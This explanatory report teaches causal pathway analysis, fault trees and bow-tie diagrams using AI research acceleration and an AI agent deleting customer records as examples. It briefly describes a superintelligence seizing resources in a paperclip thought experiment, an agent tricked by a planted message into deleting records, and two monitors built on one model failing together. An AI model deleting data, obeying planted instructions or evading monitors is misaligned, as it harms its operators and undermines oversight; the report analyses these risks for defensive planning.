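# Causal pathway analysis: mapping how preconditions in AI development lead to scenario outcomes

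## What causal pathway analysis is

Causal pathway analysis is a way of studying a possible future by working out how it could come about. The analyst starts from an end state, such as a sharp acceleration of AI research or a loss of human control over AI systems, and asks what conditions would have to hold and what events would have to happen, in what order, to produce it. The result is a set of conditions and one or more chains of events. Some analysts draw these as a diagram, and some attach probabilities to the steps. The aim is to replace a bare prediction with smaller claims that people can check or dispute one at a time.

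Causal pathway analysis is a loose label for several related methods, which different fields call by their own names. Safety engineers usually speak of risk modelling, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes as laying out the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, then estimating how likely and how severe the harm is. The paper treats threat modelling as the branch of risk modelling that usually deals with an adversary who intends the harm, such as a criminal group. Scenario mappers compare written accounts of the future to find the assumption at which they diverge. Conditional forecasters estimate the probability of one event, assuming another has happened. Convergence Analysis, an organisation that studies catastrophic risks from technology, has published "causal diagrams" of the paths to human extinction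 and comparable disasters.

Work of this kind on AI is still patchy. Touzet and colleagues complain that published attempts to estimate AI risk mostly measure what a model can do, which is only an input to the analysis. They also say that published risk scenarios seldom cover the whole chain from hazard to harm.

In this report, the outcome is the end state whose causes the analyst is tracing. A precondition is a state of the world that must hold before a later event can occur, or that makes the event much more likely. A pathway is one specific chain of events leading from preconditions to an outcome. A scenario is a description of a whole future, with one state for each factor that matters and often an account of how they came about. Usage varies elsewhere, especially for "scenario". Risk modellers generally use it to mean a single series of steps from hazard to harm, which this report calls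 a pathway.

### Necessary, sufficient and combined conditions

The definition of a precondition covers both what must hold and what merely helps, and these are worth distinguishing. A condition is necessary for an event if the event cannot happen without it, as an ordinary house fire cannot happen without oxygen. A condition is sufficient if the event always follows once the condition holds, as the fire always goes out once all the oxygen is cut off. Most of what people call causes are neither necessary nor sufficient, and the philosopher Mackie (1965) worked out what they are in *Causes and Conditions*.

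Mackie's example is a house fire that experts blame on an electrical short-circuit. The short-circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It was not sufficient either, because the house would not have caught fire if there had been nothing inflammable nearby, or if there had been an efficient sprinkler in the right spot. The combination of a short-circuit, inflammable material and no sprinkler was sufficient, and the short-circuit was an indispensable part of it because the other two conditions would not have started a fire by themselves. Mackie called such a cause an inus condition, from the initials of "insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient".

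The logic is easy to write out. The house catches fire if and only if

(short-circuit AND inflammable material AND no sprinkler) OR (overturned stove AND inflammable material AND no sprinkler) OR ...

with one bracket for every combination that suffices and contains nothing superfluous. In general form, a result P occurs if and only if (S and X) or Y. Here S is the cause in question, X is the rest of the combination to which S belongs, and Y stands for all the other sufficient combinations. S is an inus condition when neither S alone nor X alone is enough for P, and when some other combination really does occupy the place of Y.

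When a forecast is written in this form, showing that S will never hold doesn't rule out the outcome, which can still come about through another bracket. Even if S already holds, the outcome may not follow, because part of X may be missing. X may also include absences, such as the missing sprinkler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) explains that John Stuart Mill, before Mackie, took the cause of an event to be all the factors that had to be present, plus the absence of any that would have prevented it.

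Explaining a past outcome takes more checks than forecasting one. To say that the short-circuit caused a particular fire, the experts must find that the short-circuit happened, that the rest of its combination was in place, and that no other sufficient combination was present. A forecaster can skip the last check, because the house burns down whether the short-circuit or the stove starts the fire, but anyone explaining an acceleration that has already begun needs it.

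Mackie also noticed that the answer to a causal question depends on the background population the question is about, which he called the causal field. The influenza virus is part of the answer to "What causes influenza?" if the question is about human beings in general, but not if it is about why only some people exposed to the virus fall ill, because everyone in that group has been exposed. Similarly, an analyst who takes the growth of computing power for granted will leave it off the list of preconditions for an AI outcome, although the outcome may depend on it just as heavily.

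Mackie assumes that some full set of conditions guarantees the result, but nobody can write down such a set for the future of an industry. Forecasters therefore use conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. Suppose that 1,000 houses have a short-circuit in one year and 20 of them burn. The probability of a fire given a short-circuit is then 2 percent. If only one house in 5,000 burns overall, a short-circuit makes a fire a hundred times likelier than average. That is enough to make the short-circuit a precondition under the second half of the definition, even though it does not guarantee a fire.

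### How pathways and scenarios fit together

A scenario specifies which conditions hold. A pathway is one chain of events that could unfold under those conditions, and the same scenario usually allows more than one. Convergence Analysis illustrates this with bioengineering. In the longest pathway, researchers develop dangerous knowledge, the knowledge spreads, somebody uses it, a pandemic follows, civilisation collapses, and humanity dies out. Any of these steps can fail to lead to the next. For example, someone could create a pathogen without causing a pandemic, and a pandemic could occur without leading to extinction.

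Some steps can also be skipped. The knowledge doesn't have to spread if the military scientists who made the pathogen release it themselves, and nobody has to decide to use the pathogen if it escapes from the laboratory by accident. A rule against publishing dangerous research would interrupt the long chain but neither of these shorter ones. The spread of knowledge is necessary only in the long chain, but an analyst who had drawn only that chain could easily conclude that the outcome always requires it.

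Other conditions lie on several routes. In Mackie's example, a cricket team's wicket-keeper, who is also a good batsman, is injured during a match. He cannot bat in the second innings, and his substitute drops a vital catch that he would have taken. Either misfortune alone would have lost the match, so the team would still have lost if only one had been prevented, but it would have won without the injury. A condition like the injury is a better place to intervene because removing it closes both routes.

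One precondition may also be part of several scenarios. For example, computing power could keep growing both in a future where AI systems speed up AI research and in one where businesses put AI to ordinary uses while research continues at its old pace. Evidence of that growth makes both scenarios more credible but does little to show which is more likely.

### An example: the pace of AI progress doubles by 2030

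Take as the outcome that the pace of AI progress doubles by 2030, and consider three preconditions:

- (A) AI systems complete month-long research projects unaided.
- (B) The supply of computing power keeps growing.
- (C) Nobody imposes a binding slowdown.

In one pathway through these preconditions, AI systems become able to carry a project from start to finish, so a company can pursue far more projects than it has researchers. A growing supply of chips provides the computing power, and no law stops the company from running the projects. The company uses the resulting improvements to build its next model, which does the research better than the last one.

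"Doubles" needs a baseline. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Epoch puts the gain of the most advanced models at 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025. With Epoch's figure as the baseline, the outcome occurs when the best models across all companies gain about 28 points a year.

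The choice matters because a doubling may already have happened inside one company. The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. It judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. That estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the test results, and that it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. On these figures, a doubling describes Anthropic fairly well but not the industry as a whole. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative,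 so outsiders cannot easily check the estimate.

Anthropic told the investigators that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting human researchers and much less from systems working alone, according to findings quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If so, A is not necessary for a doubling. It belongs in one bracket of Mackie's formula and assisted human research in another. B and C plausibly belong in both, much as the wicket-keeper's injury contributed to both ways of losing the match.

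Precondition A does not hold in late 2026, and observers disagree about how far off it is. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evaluations, including the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured in human working time. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that this length is about one working week and doubles every 3.6 months. A month is a little over two doublings from a week, so on that trend alone AI systems would be able to complete month-long tasks around the middle of 2027.

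Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) look much less advanced in records of daily work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35 percent. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that tests favour clear-cut tasks because a machine can mark them, and that real research is messier. The comparison is not entirely fair to the agents, since OpenAI's staff may give them different work as the models improve, but the gap between half a day and a week is too large to dismiss.

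This weakness also matters for A because a month of research involves many decisions about what is worth trying. A trend based largely on checkable tasks is a doubtful guide to when AI systems will make those decisions well. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

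The public evidence on B from the Anthropic investigation is thin but favourable. The investigators saw no sign that a shortage of computing power for training or experiments would hold back progress within the next 12 months, which is only a short part of the period to 2030. They were not confident of this view, which had changed several times as more information came in. They were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. They ruled it out as Mackie's fire experts rule out the stove, but computing power still matters, just as a house needs oxygen to burn even though oxygen doesn't explain why it burned and its neighbour did not. A also draws on B directly, because agents use computing power as they work. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, 62 percent more than in September.

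C currently holds. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the leading developers to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Amodei's proposal was voluntary. The US administration has encouraged the companies to police themselves, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. The word "binding" in C matters because progress could stall while C remained true, if every leading developer kept to a voluntary slowdown.

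## Drawing the causal map

A causal map is a diagram whose nodes are events or conditions and whose arrows, called links, run from causes to effects. The political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed such diagrams in the 1970s, which he called cognitive maps, to record what social scientists know and what the people involved in a decision believe. According to *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (human-level AI) by Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019), scenario planners later adopted them and usually call them causal maps. Planners more often use the fuzzy cognitive map, a version from the 1980s that gives every link a weight so that a computer can calculate how a change in one node spreads to the rest.

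A causal map records beliefs, as Axelrod's term "cognitive map" suggests. Two experts can draw different maps of the same outcome, and every link in a tidy map can be wrong.

To draw a causal map, the analyst specifies the outcome, then reasons backward to what it requires and forward from present conditions. The analyst then joins the two chains and checks every link.

### Working from both ends

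Australian modellers drew causal maps of COVID-19 with the help of clinicians between March and July 2020, when hardly any reliable data existed. Mascaro, Wu and colleagues (2024) turned this work into a general procedure in *Causal knowledge engineering*. The team first wrote down what the maps were for. For the map of the respiratory system, they then chose two essential nodes, the virus entering the upper throat and the failure of several organs, and could leave out anything that was not on a route between them. The modellers drafted each map, clinicians corrected it in workshops and one-to-one conversations, and the modellers revised it. Mascaro and colleagues advise consulting at least three experts for each map.

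Doctors had already seen patients at both ends of that map, but a forecaster can observe only present conditions, so the outcome needs an exact description before any reasoning can start. In the running example, the outcome is a gain of about 28 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index by 2030.

Reasoning backward means asking what would have to happen just before that. Developers would have to improve their models about twice as much each year as they do now, either by finding better methods faster or by increasing training compute faster. To find better methods faster, they would need more experiments or better-chosen ones. More experiments take more research labour, either from AI systems working alone (precondition A) or from human researchers with AI assistance. Both routes need computing power (B) and no binding slowdown (C).

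Forward reasoning starts from conditions in late 2026. Agents already complete many research tasks that would take a person a few hours. If they go on improving, staff will hand them longer tasks and companies will run more experiments. But the agents and the experiments will compete for the same chips. An accident involving agents could also lead a government to impose a binding slowdown, which would end C. Backward reasoning did not reveal either effect because it only identifies what the outcome needs.

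The two chains don't quite meet. The forward chain ends with more finished experiments, and the backward chain begins with better methods. To get from one to the other, somebody has to decide which results are worth building on, and neither chain had a node for that. This decision may be the weakest point on the map, given how badly AI models did when METR asked them to design evaluations.

With that node added, the map has these links:

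| Link | How the cause would produce the effect | What could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents complete month-long projects → companies run more experiments | Agents take on projects for which a company has too few researchers | Staff cannot check the results fast enough |
| AI assists human researchers → companies run more experiments | Researchers hand over coding and start the next project sooner | Researchers spend the time they save on correcting mistakes |
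| Computing supply grows → companies run more experiments | Every agent and every experiment runs on chips | Companies sell the extra capacity to customers |
| Companies run more experiments → someone picks out the results worth using | A larger number of results contains more good ones | Most of the extra experiments test poor ideas |
| Someone picks out the results worth using → the pace doubles | Developers train the next models with the better methods | A company keeps its best model to itself, so the index does not register it |
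| A binding slowdown takes effect → companies run fewer experiments | A law caps the computing power that a developer may use for research | The law exempts research, or developers move abroad |

Arrows alone don't show whether an outcome needs all of its causes or only one of them. Experiments, for example, need both labour and computing power, but the labour can come from either of two sources. Fault trees mark this difference with AND and OR gates.

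### Checking the links

The middle column of the table matters most because an analyst who cannot say how a cause would produce its effect may have found only a correlation, or may have missed a step between the two. The entries in the last column are often worth adding to the map as separate nodes. For example, if staff cannot check results fast enough, A could be fully true without speeding up progress much.

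Mascaro and colleagues also recommend recording whether each cause makes its effect more or less likely. This helps when one cause affects an outcome through two routes with opposite effects. For example, strict safety rules for agents would probably slow research a little, which makes a doubling less likely, but they would also reduce the chance of an accident and therefore of a binding slowdown, which makes a doubling more likely. The map can't show which effect is larger, but an analyst who drew only one route would be confident of the answer and might be wrong.

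Some links come from inference alone. In the COVID-19 work, the modellers knew that infection could put the virus into the blood, and it was already accepted in medicine that viruses in the blood could injure organs directly. So they could add a link from infection to injury without any study that had observed both. Most links in a map of AI's future are inferred this way. Marking them helps, because a long chain of inferred links can look as solid as one based on observation.

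Implementation science, which studies how to get proven treatments into everyday use, has a stricter way of drawing a link. Its causal pathway diagrams separate the mechanism, which is how an action produces its effect, from the preconditions the mechanism needs to work and the moderators that strengthen or weaken the effect. Suppose a hospital sends doctors computer reminders to prescribe a certain drug. The mechanism is that the reminder brings the drug to mind when the doctor is deciding what to prescribe. A precondition is that doctors write prescriptions on the computer. A moderator is the number of other reminders they receive, since people who see dozens a day stop reading them.

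These diagrams use "precondition" only for what must hold, though the wider sense also includes some moderators. Keeping the two separate on a map is useful because a missing precondition blocks the next step, while a moderator changes its extent. For example, agents cannot run extra experiments if companies have no spare computing power, but they can still run a smaller number if staff have to check half of their work.

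### Wording the nodes

A node should be a statement that could turn out true or false. "A law that caps computing power for AI research is in force by the end of 2028" qualifies, but "regulation" does not, because it is a topic and cannot cause anything. A node such as "public alarm leads to a law" already contains a causal link, so the analyst should draw it as two nodes joined by an arrow.

Causal Power, a project the Compact Institute started in 2026, aims to map the best-known written scenarios of AI's future in a common form. It builds the maps from atomic claims, the smallest statements that someone could dispute separately. Each claim names a specific actor or system and a single state, comparison or change. If a reader could accept one part of a claim and reject another, the claim needs splitting.

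The project's example is the phrase "humans remain in the loop", which it splits into five claims:

- A human has a place in the chain of decisions.
- That human receives the information needed to judge the decision.
- There is time to act before the decision takes effect.
- The human has the authority to refuse.
- A refusal makes a difference.

A bank could employ someone to approve the loans that an AI system recommends, but send her so many that she has no time to read them. People may agree on these facts and still argue over whether humans are "in the loop", because the phrase could mean that a person approves the loans or that she reads them first.

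Precondition A can be split in the same way. "AI systems complete month-long research projects unaided" contains at least three claims: that a system can finish a project that would take a skilled researcher a month, that nobody steps in to help, and that the result is good enough for the company to use. Only the third claim connects A to the rest of the map, and a system could satisfy the first two while producing mostly worthless research.

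The project also aims for claims that people can check. It replaces "AI can replace most human workers" with the question of whether, before 2030, an AI system will complete, without help, more than 80 percent of the tasks in a named collection that take human experts over a week. The two are not equivalent, since a system could pass this test while employers kept their staff, either because jobs involve responsibilities that the tasks leave out or because customers want to deal with people. An analyst who rewords a node this way should keep the original beside it and treat the checkable version as evidence for it.

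How far to split nodes depends on what the map is for. Mascaro and colleagues drew several correct maps of the route from infection to organ failure, some with two nodes and some with many more, and found no reason to prefer one until they knew its purpose. Two nodes are enough if doctors can only stop the virus from entering the throat, but the map needs a node for lung infection if they may also be able to protect the cells of the lungs. Likewise, someone forecasting the pace of research can use a single node for "the supply of computing power keeps growing", while an official who decides on permits for power stations needs separate nodes for chips and electricity. Mascaro and colleagues add that it often helps to use concepts that experts already think in and people already collect data on, even where finer ones exist.

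### Finding where scenarios part ways

Once two written scenarios are in the same form, an analyst can look for the first claim on which they differ, which forecasters call a crux. Causal Power distinguishes disagreements about the links from disagreements about the values on them. Two forecasters who expect the same chain of events five years apart share what the project calls a world model but hold different scenarios within it. If they disagree about what causes what, they have different world models, even if they agree on a date.

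The analysis compares scenarios including AI 2027, AI as Normal Technology and Gradual Disempowerment. In AI 2027, automating AI research gives whoever is ahead a decisive advantage. AI as Normal Technology holds that businesses and governments will adopt AI slowly, much as factories adopted electricity. In Gradual Disempowerment, people lose influence bit by bit as AI systems replace them in the economy, culture and government.

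AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology differ on how fast a technical lead turns into power. If the rest of society adopts AI much more slowly than developers improve it, a lead may not be decisive. AI 2027 also branches into different outcomes, because the limits on training the most advanced models depend on whether the United States and China reach a deal.

The project places the split between AI as Normal Technology and Gradual Disempowerment at the claim "Defensive AI becomes stronger than offensive AI over time", but explains the split by how fast AI is adopted. In AI as Normal Technology, adoption lags behind invention, whereas in Gradual Disempowerment, competition pushes states to adopt AI faster. Somebody could believe that defence will win and still expect rapid adoption, so by the project's own rule these should be two claims. The claim about adoption seems to be the real crux. This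 mistake is easy to spot on a map and would be hard to find in two long essays, which is a reason to draw a map.

The Compact Institute expects its maps to omit some causal relationships and to show others at the wrong level of detail. It also warns that a clean set of pathways can suggest more certainty than the evidence supports. It treats the maps as working models for others to contest, and plans to build four or five with help from the people who wrote the scenarios. So far it has published illustrations of the technique, so there is no evidence yet that the maps change anyone's mind or improve forecasts.

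### Why the 2009 roadmap stopped at milestones

Researchers had tried something similar for the technology itself in 2009, when a small workshop set out to agree on a path from the AI of the day to human-level AI, with milestones for measuring progress. Gruetzemacher and Paradice report that the organisers invited 13 experts, all of whom worked mainly on human-level AI. The experts could agree on very little, and each tended to favour a roadmap that suited their own research. The organisers concluded that human-level AI was like a mountain peak with many ways up, and that nobody could tell which was easiest.

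Seven tasks remained, laid out on a grid whose axes came from two theories of how children's minds develop. Learning what a preschool child learns was among the easier tasks, while learning to play all kinds of video games spanned every level of development. Near the top were the Wozniak test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the Nilsson test, in which it has to do ordinary paid jobs. No arrows connected the tasks, so the grid didn't show which had to come first. It also dated quickly. Gruetzemacher and Paradice estimated that by 2019 progress in games and language had cast doubt on over half of it, although they warned that this didn't mean AI was halfway to human level.

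Gruetzemacher and Paradice proposed drawing a network, and favoured a technique called scenario network mapping. About 20 people meet for several days and produce 30 to 50 linked scenarios, where traditional scenario planning produces between two and eight. Each scenario is a node that covers much less than a whole future, and each arrow is a causal relation. Each node is also a system of smaller parts, so a group can work on one piece in detail and still see where it fits in the whole. To involve more experts, Gruetzemacher and Paradice suggested repeated surveys of up to 500 people, or a public wiki of proposed designs.

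A network suits the problem that made the 2009 workshop fail. Thirteen people who each believe in a different route can put all their routes on the same map, and they only have to agree on where the routes cross. But Gruetzemacher and Paradice offer the workshop's failure as their best evidence for the new techniques, and it shows only that the old one failed. They also acknowledge that planners usually apply scenario mapping to the markets, economic conditions and pace of research around a new technology, rather than to its technical parts.

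A network would not make up for a narrow choice of experts, though, because experts from the same field tend to leave the same things off the map.

### Looking for more than one kind of cause

A workshop can also miss causes because of how its organisers pose the question. *Augmenting the Intuitive Logics scenario planning method for a more comprehensive analysis* (Derbyshire and Wright, 2017) makes this criticism of Intuitive Logics, the standard form of scenario planning. In that method, according to Wright's lecture slides, small groups write storylines with the key events, their order and the reasons for them. Understanding causes is one of the method's main aims, but organisers often leave "cause" undefined, and participants draw arrows of influence rather loosely.

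According to Derbyshire and Wright, the result is too much attention to what Aristotle called the efficient cause, the person or force that brings something about. Their remedy is a step-by-step procedure that also covers the other three kinds of cause Aristotle distinguished: material, formal and final. In the usual example of a house, the builder is the efficient cause and the architect's plan is the formal cause, as the textbook chapter *Aristotle's Four Causes* explains. The bricks and timber are the material cause, and the final cause is the house's purpose, to shelter people.

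In the running example, a storyline about efficient causes would be a series of decisions: a company sets its agents to work on research, a rival does the same, and a government holds back from legislating. The material causes include chips and electricity. The formal cause is how a company organises research, including which projects staff may leave to agents and who approves the results. The final cause is what the companies want, such as a lead over their competitors. Purposes are easy to leave off a map, but a company that no longer expected to profit from faster research might stop paying for it even if A, B and C all held.

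The four questions are best for finding candidate conditions, but they don't show that a condition matters. A workshop could list many material causes that would be present whatever the outcome. Each candidate still has to pass Mackie's test: it must belong to a combination of conditions that is sufficient for the outcome but would not be sufficient without it.

*The critical role of history in scenario thinking* (Bradfield, Derbyshire and Wright, 2016) makes a related proposal to move the study of the past from the periphery of the standard method to its center. The paper argues that this improves thinking about how the future could differ from the past. For the map above, planners could look up how often a technology's developers have stopped at a government's request. They would learn more about C from this than from discussing what governments might do.

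### Sudden and accumulating pathways

So far the map has reached its outcome through a few large steps. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that work on AI catastrophes (human extinction or irreversible decline) has concentrated on even simpler pathways and neglected a different kind.

In what she calls the decisive pathway, a superintelligent system causes the catastrophe abruptly. Her example is the thought experiment of a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips. It takes over computing resources, which makes it better at taking over more, and spreads through factories, power grids and markets until nobody can stop it. In the accumulative pathway, many AI systems each do limited damage in their own part of society. The damage builds up and interacts, making society less able to recover, until an event it could once have survived causes a collapse.

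The two pathways differ in their source (one system or many), in how the damage spreads (through everything at once or within particular clusters such as finance or the news), and in how the catastrophe develops (by rapid acceleration or by a gradual loss of resilience).

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative pathway with a story set in 2040. Fabricated media have made public debate almost impossible, criminals hack household devices, governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash markets that were already unstable, and riots break out among people who no longer trust official information. Governments are too busy with domestic problems to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

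Reasoning backward from the collapse leads first to the cyberattack, and an analyst who stopped there would recommend protecting the grids. In Mackie's terms, though, the attack is only one of several events that could complete a sufficient combination, and the weakened state of society belongs to all of those combinations. The map therefore needs nodes for conditions that build up over years. "Society is fragile" is too vague to be a node. "Most people in the country disbelieve emergency announcements" would be better, because a survey could check it and it is clear how such disbelief would make a blackout worse.

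Accumulating pathways also contain loops. For example, more surveillance provokes resistance, which leads governments to increase surveillance. Convergence Analysis acknowledges that it did not design its diagrams of paths to catastrophe for slow catastrophes or feedback loops, and many kinds of causal map, including Bayesian networks, do not allow loops. Analysts usually solve this by giving each node a date. In the running example, better models do better research, which produces better models. An analyst can draw this as a chain from the models of 2027 to the research of 2027 and then to the models of 2028. The chain has no loop and, unlike a circle, shows how fast the process runs, so the analyst can ask what might interrupt it in any given year.

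It is still unclear how plausible the accumulative pathway is. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that damage can spread quickly around the world, but it is weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since the world recovered. The story of 2040 also relies on a very large final shock, a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents. Such an attack might do terrible harm to a healthy society too, so we can't tell from the story how much the earlier erosion contributes.

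Another objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic and calls for monitoring the thresholds beyond which systems stop recovering. She accepts that such monitoring needs much more development and suggests computer simulations as a next step. Until those exist, an accumulative map can show what to monitor, but not how close systems are to those thresholds.

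### Language models as map-drawers

Drawing a causal map takes a lot of experts' time, so researchers have tested whether language models can do some of the work. *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?* (Shaposhnyk, Zahorska and Yanushkevich, 2025) describes a test of now-old versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude, using a table of 400 records on sleep, health and lifestyle. One model proposed 12 causal links between items such as stress, occupation and hours of sleep, and the other confirmed 10 of them.

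The researchers compared the language models' map with one drawn by human experts and one derived statistically from the data. The statistical map contained some absurd links, such as a person's occupation influencing their age and gender. The language models' map had fewer such errors. This is the study's most persuasive result, because the fact that jobs don't change people's ages cannot be learned from a table of numbers.

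The other results are only weak evidence for the language models' map. It had the lowest average entropy, a measure of how uncertain a network's probabilities are, at 1.42 against 1.48 for each of the other two maps. But a network can be confident and wrong, and the human experts' map had the lowest median entropy. A statistical test supported 11 of the language models' 12 links, but it also supported 12 of the 13 links in the statistical map, including the ones from occupation to age and gender. Passing the test is therefore little evidence that an arrow points the right way.

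The comparison with people was also undemanding, since Shaposhnyk and colleagues describe their human experts as having limited knowledge of the case. The first model's prompt template included links that a statistical method had already suggested, so the model did not have to start from nothing.

The checking model's additions are more promising for maps of AI's future. It named several possible confounders, which are common causes that make two things go together even where neither causes the other. They included depression, income and the freedom to adjust one's working hours, none of which the table recorded. An analyst could similarly use a language model to review a finished map and suggest missing causes and blocked links. Relying on it for the whole map would be riskier. The model was probably trained on the same published scenarios the analyst has read and may repeat their arrows,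 and there is no comparable table of past AI transitions to check them against.

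## Fault trees, event trees and bow-tie diagrams

Safety engineers use three types of diagram to show logic that the arrows in a causal map leave out. A fault tree starts from an outcome (the "top event") and works back to the combinations of events that would produce it. An event tree starts from an initial event and works forward through the barriers that may hold or fail. A bow-tie diagram joins the two at a central event, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right.

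*Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) traces fault trees to American aerospace and missile programmes of the early 1960s. Early in the Apollo project, a calculation put the probability of getting astronauts to the Moon and back so low that NASA avoided putting numbers on risk until after the Challenger accident of 1986. The nuclear industry took up probabilistic methods after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The US nuclear regulator had been running a course on system safety since 1975, and its *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) became the standard reference.

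### Combinations that suffice

Suppose a company lets an AI agent work on its customer database, and the top event is that the agent deletes live records. Three conditions matter, and in this section the letters stand for these rather than for the preconditions of the running example:

- (A) The agent has permission to delete records.
- (B) The agent misreads an instruction from staff.
- (C) An outsider plants a message that tricks the agent.

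The top event occurs if (A and B) or (A and C). In the fault tree, an OR gate sits directly under the top event, with two AND gates below it. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all of the gate's inputs occur, while one input is enough for an OR gate.

A cut set is any combination of events that suffices for the top event. It is minimal if every event in it is needed, as the University of Nottingham's *Fault Tree Analysis* explains. To find the minimal cut sets, the analyst works down from the top, starting a new line for each input of an OR gate and writing all the inputs of an AND gate on the same line. Here the OR gate gives two lines, which the AND gates expand to {A, B} and {A, C}. The analyst then strikes out any line that contains every event in another. {A, B, C} is also a cut set, but it is not minimal, because the agent would delete the records even without C. The minimal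 cut sets are {A, B} and {A, C}, and each is one bracket of Mackie's formula.

The analyst could also have drawn the tree as A and (B or C). That tree would look different but have the same minimal cut sets, so two people checking whether their trees are logically equivalent should compare the cut sets rather than the drawings.

The cut sets also show where to intervene. Both contain A, so withdrawing the agent's permission to delete blocks every route. Clearer instructions would remove B, but the outsider's message could still cause the damage through {A, C}. If the agent has to keep its permission, the company must prevent both B and C.

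A fault tree for the running example has two minimal cut sets, one for research by AI systems working alone and one for research by people with AI assistance. If agents turned out worse than expected, people with AI assistance could still do the research, but a chip shortage or a binding slowdown would block both routes.

Real fault trees can have thousands of cut sets. Touzet and colleagues suggest using the minimal ones to decide what to quantify first, since they are the most direct routes to failure. A minimal cut set with only one event deserves particular attention because that event alone is enough to cause the failure.

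### Putting numbers on the gates

If two events X and Y are independent, so that one happening does not change the probability of the other, the gates follow two formulas:

P(X and Y) = P(X) × P(Y)

P(X or Y) = 1 − (1 − P(X)) × (1 − P(Y))

The OR formula subtracts the probability that neither event happens from one. Suppose that in a given year A has a probability of 0.5, B of 0.1 and C of 0.2. The probability of B or C is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.28, and multiplying by the probability of A gives 0.14 for the top event. Withdrawing the permission would reduce this to zero, perfect instructions to 0.10, and stopping every planted message to 0.05.

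Applying the OR formula to the two routes gives too high a probability, because the routes share A and so are not independent. The probabilities are 0.05 for {A, B} and 0.10 for {A, C}, which the formula combines to give 0.145. The error is small in this tree, but it can grow when many routes run through the same few events.

Shared causes do more harm under an AND gate. Say the company installs two monitoring programs, each of which misses one deletion in ten. If they fail independently, both miss the same deletion once in a hundred times. But if both run on the same language model, a trick that fools one will probably fool the other. The correct formula for any two events is

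P(X and Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X)

If the second program misses 80 percent of what the first one misses, the chance that both fail is 8 percent, eight times the original estimate. Under an OR gate, assuming independence makes the estimate too high instead of too low. The chance that at least one of the two programs misses a deletion would be 19 percent if they were independent, but it is only 12 percent here because they often fail together.

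Engineers can add the shared cause, such as a blind spot in the language model, to the tree as a separate event and connect it to both programs. A Bayesian network works better when many events depend on one another. Touzet and colleagues complain that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependence. Their example is phishing, in which criminals send fake messages to steal passwords. Attackers learn from their first hundred failures, so an analyst who treats every attempt as independent will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds.

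### From the central event to the consequences

A fault tree ends with the agent deleting the records. To find out how bad that would be, the analyst draws an event tree, which starts with the deletion and shows whether each barrier works or fails, in the order they come into play. If the company's monitoring program fails to stop the agent 30 percent of the time, and a backup fails in 10 percent of those cases, both barriers fail 3 percent of the time.

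| Does the program stop the agent? | Does the backup work? | Result | Probability in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not needed | The company loses a few records | 0.14 × 0.7 = 0.098 |
| No | Yes | Service stops while staff restore the records | 0.14 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.0378 |
| No | No | The company loses the records for good | 0.14 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0042 |

Each probability after the first is conditional on the events before it. The three results add up to 0.14 because one of them must follow the deletion.

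A bow-tie diagram puts the fault tree to the left of the deletion and the event tree to the right. Preventive barriers go on the left, and mitigative barriers, which limit the damage, go on the right. The backup is mitigative and helps whether the agent misread an instruction or was tricked, which is a good reason to invest in mitigative barriers when the causes are uncertain.

The shape of the diagram can hide a connection between its two sides, though. An agent with permission to delete records may well have permission to delete backups too. If so, condition A, on the left, also makes a barrier on the right more likely to fail, and the 10 percent is too low.

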